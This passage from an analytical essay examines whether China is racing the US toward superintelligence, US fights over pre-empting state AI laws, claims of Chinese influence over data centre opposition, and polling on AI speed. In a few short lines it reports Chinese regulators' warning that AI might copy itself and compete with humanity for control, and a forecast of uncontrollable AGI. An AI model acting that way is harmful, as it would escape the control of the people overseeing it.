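Companies' self-interest explains what they want America to do about the race better than it explains why they all describe one. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports because it fears that China could overtake America with powerful AI, while Nvidia opposes them on the grounds that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business reasonably well, but both companies describe a race even though their business interests differ.

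A warning can also be reasonable even if the people giving it benefit from it, as Compton's 1942 warning about a German bomb was. So the way to judge whether China is racing is to look at what China is doing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is also narrower than some of his readers may think, because it concerns a race to superintelligence. Many people who describe AI as a contest mean something broader. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) calls the competition to harness AI the defining technological rivalry of a generation. In his abstract, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Chinese officials also talk about rivalry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, as Mint's *China also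 thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported.

### What China's plans contain

The 2017 plan is the best evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI. But it does not show that China wants to lead in the way Aschenbrenner had in mind, and later plans have mostly been about putting AI to use.

The most important of these policy documents is AI Plus, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. It is modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 policy for spreading the internet through the economy, and is mainly meant to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear in it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through many industries without giving any country a single moment of victory. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more literally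 as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean AI that works in many sectors, while an American would mean a machine that matches people at most mental work.

China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, says the government will "explore development paths" towards AGI. But Business Standard's *Beyond AI* shows that this is one item in a long list that also includes AI agents, robots, quantum technology, 6G, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that training ever larger language models will be enough. Both he and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI needs a body that can act on the physical world. If the government took their advice, it would spend less on giant data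 centres and more on robots.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of the influential advisers to the Chinese government are not convinced that AGI is close, and that it is unclear whether the country's top leaders want it. They also point to Chinese work on safety. In February 2025 Chinese scientists and policy specialists, with government support, founded a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That July Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which China calls for global solidarity, common technical standards, and AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

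The governance plan is weaker evidence than AI Plus. Li presented it to an international conference, and China would gain influence if other countries adopted standards it had helped to write. A government gives up very little by calling for cooperation, and the call does not commit China to any limit on what its companies may train. AI Plus, by contrast, sets out what ministries, provinces and companies should work on. If Chinese leaders secretly cared most about superintelligence, they would be misdirecting their own officials by telling them to put AI into factories.

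Chinese regulators warned in the 2025 edition of their AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a national AI conference that AI must always remain under human control. But the engineers at leading Chinese laboratories who spoke to Mint considered loss of control a distant problem, because they believed their models were still months or more behind America's.

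### Signs of a race for superintelligence

The clearest Chinese statement of an aim to build superintelligence came from a company. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap in which AGI was a stage on the way to superintelligence. Like American executives, Wu had commercial reasons to talk this way, because Alibaba rents out computing power and would sell more of it if customers believed him. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI.

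Alibaba has set aside 380 billion yuan, about $54 billion, for computing and AI infrastructure, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). Most Chinese developers have far less. By spring 2026, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* concludes that Chinese developers are racing in other areas, partly because they lack chips and partly because the government wants other things from them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, lists these areas as efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines.

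The shortage of chips makes Chinese companies' behaviour hard to interpret. They might be making their models cheaper to train and run because their aims are modest, or because they want superintelligence but can't buy enough chips.

State support has grown since Wu's speech. In September 2026 China's industry ministry set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan, or about $534 billion, of investment in information infrastructure over the plan's five years. For the most ambitious projects it wants single clusters of up to 100,000 AI chips, which very few companies can build.

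The target is weaker evidence of a race than it first appears. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 40% a year, and capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. Officials may have chosen a figure they expected to beat, but the target alone is hardly a crash programme. The computing power could also run AI services in hospitals and schools just as well as it could train a frontier model. The large clusters are more significant, because training a very large model takes many linked chips. Before the announcement, Transformer noted that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise its computing power, which the publication considered necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. A few huge clusters under state control would be a step towards centralisation, though much would depend on who got to use them.

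The Chinese state has also long funded AI. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report relayed in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. When Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, he told officials and entrepreneurs to make full use of the country's ability to concentrate resources on major projects. The report describes his priority as applications in factories, hospitals and classrooms, and the exhibits he saw included robotic hands threading a needle, though a leader planning a race to superintelligence might also have made his remark about resources. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes a government obsessed with adoption and state control.

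The evidence suggests that China wants to be strong in AI generally and is keeping AGI open as an option. If so, the race argument is somewhat weaker, mainly in the version where the first country to build superintelligence dominates the rest, because a China that isn't aiming for superintelligence is less likely to get there first if America slows down. The argument Prasad and Welch make is hardly affected, because a country that uses AI widely in its factories and its army could gain a dangerous advantage without trying to build AGI. A country that is not racing may also refuse to slow down. Chinese leaders might easily give up a superintelligence programme if they never wanted one, but limits on training general models would also hold back AI Plus.

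### Whether race talk creates the race

Critics of race framing fear that it will cause a real race through the security dilemma. Chinese leaders have thought of AI mainly as a tool for industry, but American talk of dominance and the chip controls might convince them that AI is decisive, and they would then invest more in frontier models and domestic chips. In June, Cambridge researchers published a collection of essays on the framing, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection argues that the framing is powerful more because it can fulfil itself than because it is accurate.

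There is some direct evidence that American statements have weakened the case for caution in China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said that the plan's opening line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it matches exactly the mechanism the critics have in mind.

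American restrictions have also cut some of the contacts through which each side might have reassured the other. The US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and the international network of AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out.

The evidence about chips is stronger. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that American restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. According to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Exame, Chinese manufacturers want to increase their output of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) more than twenty-five-fold by 2030. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. That would be dangerous even if China never tried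 to build superintelligence.

Advocates of racing answer that China's ambitions came first. The 2017 plan preceded the chip controls by five years. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 already included AI and semiconductors among seven frontier technologies, and the state had been funding AI companies since 2000. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the Communist Party's interest in technology further back, to the role of science in rescuing China from foreign aggression and internal collapse, though it also counts present American pressure as a strong influence. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates more often claim that China would race whatever America did than that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. The first claim is convenient for them because, if it is true, American provocation does no harm.

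The dates don't show whether American hostility made China more interested in AGI. The 2017 plan shows that China wanted to lead in AI before America restricted its access to chips, but it doesn't show that China wanted superintelligence. More Chinese executives and officials have talked about AGI since 2022, but they could equally be responding to American hostility or to ChatGPT, which came out a month after the chip controls and showed what large models could do. The two events were so close together that it is almost impossible to separate their effects by looking at what China did afterwards. Better evidence would come from inside the Chinese government, such as officials quoting American speeches when they asked for AGI funding.

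Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing to superintelligence and warns that race talk could make it race, but these claims are in some tension. By the autumn of 2026, China had faced American chip controls for nearly four years and race talk for nine. If it still wasn't racing, the provocation had not been very effective. Critics of the race argument can answer that large states change course slowly, and that Chen's language and the planned clusters of 100,000 chips may be the start of the change. But they would then have to be less confident that China isn't racing.

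### What published plans cannot reveal

A secret superintelligence programme would not appear in any of these plans, just as the Soviet biological weapons programme did not appear in anything Moscow published. Rendall and colleagues allow for that possibility when they write that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

Still, a superintelligence programme would be difficult to hide completely. It would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best engineers, all of which foreign analysts could look for. They could also look for the kind of silence in scientific journals that alerted Flerov to the American bomb project. Chinese AI companies continue to publish the weights of strong models, with their government's encouragement. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI has so far seen nothing like the secrecy and technology controls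 of the nuclear arms race. But a company can publish one model while keeping a better one to itself, so openness makes a secret programme less likely without ruling it out.

Leaders can also change their minds, and the data centres China is building for ordinary uses could later train frontier models. The Americans who believed in a missile gap had assumed that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could. Someone who relied only on Chinese plans might make the opposite mistake and assume that China could not build superintelligence quickly because it had not yet decided to try.

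## The race argument in disputes over AI laws and public opposition

American politicians and companies cite China's progress in AI even when they oppose laws that would not pause AI development. Since 2025 they have mainly targeted state AI legislation. They favor *federal pre-emption*, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws.

### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as quoted by the law professor Gilad Abiri in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Cruz suggested stopping states from regulating AI, and later that month the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year "moratorium" on state AI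 regulation. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced AI laws would have lost federal broadband money. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Supporters usually argued both that companies could not follow a different set of rules in every state and that China would benefit if they had to try. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that a country in a global race should not "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations". The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

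Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

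The 99-1 margin exaggerates the defeat of the race argument, because Cruz himself voted with the majority after his compromise failed. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, had said in May that "we want to win against China". After the vote she said that Congress could now write a federal framework that would accelerate American leadership, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She wanted the United States to lead as much as Cruz did, but didn't think state consumer protection laws endangered that lead.

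Cruz said that China, California's governor and the leader of a teachers' union had all "hated the moratorium". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that Cruz did not mention the many Republican officials who had also opposed it.

### Executive action and the bills of 2026

After another attempt to attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Sacks later defended the order by saying that 50 different regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (WTOP News, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

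In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws on AI development. The request would have left states free to enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, and local authorities free to decide where data centres could go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The exception for data centres is odd if the overriding concern was developing AI faster than China, since a town that refuses a data centre slows AI development more directly than a state that requires a safety report. It makes more sense as a political choice, because electricity prices were rising and midterm elections were due in November.

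The order achieved little at first. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* noted that the Commerce Department's review of onerous state laws was still stalled in May 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act. By then Colorado had replaced that act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker version based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group's complaint that the new act dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The replacement was the administration's clearest success, though it is uncertain how much the lawsuits, rather than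 objections within Colorado, led to it.

Congress meanwhile considered a different kind of pre-emption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI is built. In return, it would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the terms.

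A narrower bill by the same two members, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, Trahan began rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen months after Cruz's hearing, Congress had passed no law that pre-empted state AI rules.

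### The European delay

European politicians have a weaker reason to invoke the race, since Europe has no lead in frontier AI to protect. Their version of the argument concerns competitiveness, the ability of European companies to compete with American and Chinese ones. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That April, the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, and asked companies how it could reduce the burden on small firms of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

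The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. It did so partly to cut costs for European firms and partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Because the duties concern how companies use AI, the delay did little to speed up the training of frontier models.

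It may not do much for competitiveness either. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, attributes most of Europe's technology gap to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. She accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for smaller firms.

### Mutually Assured Deregulation

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, first published his article in August 2025. Its title plays on "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower could survive a nuclear war. He argues that countries drop their safeguards for fear of one another and all end up less secure. He calls the reasoning behind this the *Regulation Sacrifice*. It holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring,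 so a state should win first and write rules afterwards.

He doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security, but finds that deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise only if three things were true: the lead it produced lasted, the rules slowed companies down appreciably, and getting ahead added more security than removing the safeguards took away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On a ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it appears, because good models all score near the top of an old test. A short lead can also be used to argue for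 racing, as Sacks did when he said that every month counted. Abiri answers that a country would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. But he concedes that this might be rational if even a year's superiority were decisive, as the most worried advocates of racing believe.

Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. These comparisons show that good regulators are faster than bad ones, but not that companies move faster with regulation than without it. The investment figure probably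 also reflects which firms completed the scheme. Another study of the scheme, which Abiri also cites, found that funding for participants rose by only 15%.

One of Abiri's examples counts against him. To show that China does regulate AI, he notes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment, which is as long as the low end of Sacks's estimate of the American lead. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit, so the first delay may have been unusually long. China also softened its rules for generative AI in 2023, dropping a plan to license every service in advance but keeping censorship and security checks. He reads this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, though he admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is more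 circumstantial.

Abiri argues that deregulation harms security in three stages. If governments abandon disclosure rules and liability, Abiri expects more cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term. Over the following years, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, with little to stop them unless models and orders for synthetic DNA are checked. In the long term, countries racing to build AGI might deploy systems that nobody could control. Hostile states and criminals would also face many of these dangers but could exploit them too, so a country might weaken itself by hurrying even if it stayed ahead.

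This argument is persuasive for safeguards that directly address those dangers, but many of the laws in the American dispute have little to do with them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes and privacy among the subjects of recent state legislation. Such laws neither stop anyone from building a biological weapon nor do much to help China. Texas, for instance, requires health care providers to tell patients when AI is used to answer them, which can't delay the training of a frontier model.

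### Compliance costs and conflicting rules

Supporters of pre-emption have a better case when they talk about the combined burden of many laws. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, pointed out that some online safety laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that websites need to do so. States may also define an AI product differently, so a company may not know which laws apply. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Schruers argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of states whose laws are difficult to follow.

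American banking shows that this can happen. Abiri himself reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or other products.

Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, replied in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was "no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws". But companies that can comply may still lose time doing so. Supporting the race argument requires an estimate of that lost time for companies that train frontier models, and neither Schruers's example nor the banking figures provide one. A rule that covers only companies with over $500 million in revenue would also spare the small firms that Schruers worries about.

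The argument against a patchwork of state AI laws doesn't depend on China. Fifty sets of rules would be just as inconvenient if America had no rival, and one strict national law would solve the problem as well as one lenient law. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft paired a single standard with compulsory audits. Anyone who also objects to that standard must object to what the rules require rather than to how many sets there are.

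Technology companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state laws might undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. Butler says that in 2025 AI companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees, which fund election campaigns. These actions do not show whether executives believed what they said about China.

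Officials' other decisions help show whether they believe the race argument. The administration that warned that state laws could jeopardise the US lead had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped. Advanced chips would do far more to close the gap than a disclosure law in Colorado could. Sacks might still be sincere, since he describes a race for customers, but the most alarming reasons for blocking state laws don't apply to that race.

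### From bad policy to bad motives

Some politicians argue, rightly or wrongly, that cautious policies would do harm, without attacking the people who want them. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", and that this threatened every American. He also wanted technology companies to make AI safer.

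Trump went further that month, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. He told reporters in Ireland that "a lot of negative forces", which he did not name, were warning of dangers that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", said that only China was happy about it, and warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports both statements. Roytburg's *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) presents his position as a rejection of voters who had turned against AI. A few days later Trump accused liberals of wanting the "decimation, or destruction, of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump says he will create 'AI Force'* (2026).

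These statements are the clearest evidence for the claim that the race argument makes caution look disloyal. Anyone who doubted the value of a local data centre could wonder whether Trump meant them, whereas Oppenheimer's accusers had to name him and hear his answer.

### Claims of Chinese influence over data centres

Other officials said foreigners were behind the opposition. In May 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said of the protests against data centres: "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." In June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, asked the FBI and Trump's science advisers for evidence of foreign campaigns. He said the country was "locked in a race with China" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*). Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice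 Department to investigate. In September House Republicans urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits with alleged links to China (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

There was at least one real Chinese operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose operators posed as Americans online. From late 2025 to early 2026 they produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. It found that their posts got little attention. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations. OpenAI needs data centres and would gain if the public saw opposition to them as Chinese propaganda, so its finding that the posts got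 little attention is more credible.

The complaint about electricity bills also had a basis in fact. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to turn Americans against data centers* cites a Bloomberg investigation that found price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres.

Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, made the most specific accusation. He said his staff had found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese government against his planned data centre there, and named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to previous years. Both organisations denied the accusation, and O'Leary did not answer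 NPR's questions, according to KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). He later agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of Utah's Senate raised concerns.

Guthrie's letter relied on reports from two advocacy groups. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, described a campaign by Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists. Part of its evidence was that Senator Bernie Sanders had invited two Chinese experts to a public panel on the dangers of AI. Power the Future, which promotes fossil fuels, found similar wording about water, energy and utility bills in campaign materials from Virginia, Wisconsin and Georgia, and called it "too similar to be coincidental". Campaigners copy one another and data centres cause similar problems in different places, so the similarity may well not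 be a coincidence, but it would show only that Americans were coordinating with each other. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* reports that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed data centre projects were Republicans.

The allegation about money is harder to dismiss. Cotton claimed that nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, had paid groups that oppose data centres. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party has funded fringe groups that now campaign against data centres, and that these groups helped to block a project in one or two places. Many angry residents also opposed those projects, and Masley concludes that local opposition is far larger than anything foreigners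 have contributed. Several groups named by the Bitcoin Policy Institute told The Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement.

Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much." He said Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres, but he could not rule out secret payments. China also has a motive, and accounts linked to it have previously attacked companies trying to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths (The Next Web, 2026). Investigating is therefore reasonable, but Burgum and O'Leary announced the result before anyone had established it. As of June 2026, federal agencies had reached no verified conclusion, according to The Western Journal's *Congressmen Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns' Are Behind Data Center Revolt*.

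O'Leary had money in the project he was defending, and NPR found that many other wealthy people who promoted the theory had investments in AI. The reporting does not show that Cotton or Guthrie had a similar financial interest. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) reports that Cotton acknowledged Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. His claim that China might exploit those concerns is much easier to defend than Burgum's.

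### States that acted anyway

The race argument has not stopped states from regulating frontier AI. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar one that December, days after Trump's executive order, and Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The resistance to Washington includes Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, intends to reintroduce a bill on safety plans, which he withdrew in 2026. He opposes a three-year federal freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

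California's and New York's laws, however, are about disclosure. They set no limit on how powerful a model may be or how fast a company may build it, so a legislator could vote for one and still believe that America must not slow down. The laws are evidence against the broad claim that rivalry with China makes all regulation impossible, but not against the narrower claim that it makes governments refuse real restraint.

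Opponents of data centres have caused more actual delay. Local resistance blocked or delayed dozens of projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion in potential investment, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by The Next Web. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres. Opponents mostly talk about electricity, water and land, and seldom about superintelligence. Appeals to the race with China seem less persuasive to people worried about their own electricity bills, although rural protesters never had to decide whether America should give up its lead.

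In the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had been a major factor in their vote. That month, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to curb the dangers of AI without sacrificing American leadership.

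## Opinion polls and survey experiments

AI mattered to many voters in November 2026, but that does not show whether they accepted the race argument. Pollsters have mostly asked about parts of it separately. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and most also think the United States should stay ahead of China.

### Too fast, but ahead of China

In a September 2026 poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, complained that America could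 surely do better than "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

In February 2026 Pew asked a similar question but let people answer that they were not sure. Of those surveyed, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The share who said AI was moving too fast was almost the same in the AP-NORC poll. That poll made people choose an answer, so those without a firm opinion may have chosen "about right".

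Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI over the summer. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans. Trump had rejected a slowdown by then, and some Republicans may have followed him. But two pollsters with different methods can easily get different results for one party, and nobody asked the same people twice.

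CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026 (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it. Most also said that America must develop AI faster than China.

The share of Americans who consider US leadership in AI important depends partly on which answers are counted as "important". In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate its importance from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning critical to the national interest. In response, 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) presents this as a "resounding yes" to the view that America must win. Pew asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026, and 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, which brings the total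 to 77%, so the two surveys may have found much the same opinion.

Neither survey mentioned any downside of leading, and views differed widely by party and age. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over, but 26% among those under 30. Of the under-30s, 36% said leading was not too important or not important at all.

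The same Pew survey found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, 12% think the United States is, 18% think the two are about equal, and 33% are not sure. People who think China is ahead could conclude that the United States should hurry to catch up, or that it has less to lose by slowing down, but Pew did not ask which conclusion they drew.

The belief that China is ahead in AI predates DeepSeek's success. In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), a research group then at Oxford, asked half of its American sample to rate AI research in the United States and the other half to rate China's. In the first group, 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, and in the second, 53% gave Chinese research those ratings. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published by the consultancy Public First in June 2026, clear majorities in 11 countries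 said China was ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

### Why people can want both

When pollsters ask about slowing AI and beating China in separate questions, respondents can support both without having to choose between them. Even if a majority supports each goal, the two majorities may consist largely of different people. If 60% of a sample wants slower AI and 60% wants to beat China, as few as 20% might want both.

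Some people may also think of different things when asked about leadership and about speed. RAND asked about leadership in AI "development and use", which could include using AI to improve hospitals or strengthen the army. Someone could want America to lead in those uses and still be alarmed at how quickly companies are training more powerful models.

But many Americans also want to slow China down. In March 2025, the polling company Change Research found that a majority of registered voters supported both keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). In a 2023 poll, 71% of Americans disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, according to China Brief's *Survey* (2024). A voter with these views can want America to slow down and stay ahead without contradiction,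 as long as export controls slow China by at least as much. That voter rejects the claim that the rival will not slow down, or at least thinks America can force it to. The Trump administration's approval of chip sales to China makes this position harder to put into practice.

### Polls that force a choice

Some pollsters make people choose between caution and racing. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, put two such questions to 1,040 Americans in June 2024, TIME reported. Fox News, which hires a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its polls jointly, asked about 1,000 registered voters a similar question in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) gives the results. In May 2026, Fox asked another sample of the same size about regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara,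 2026) covers that poll.

| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% |
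| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |

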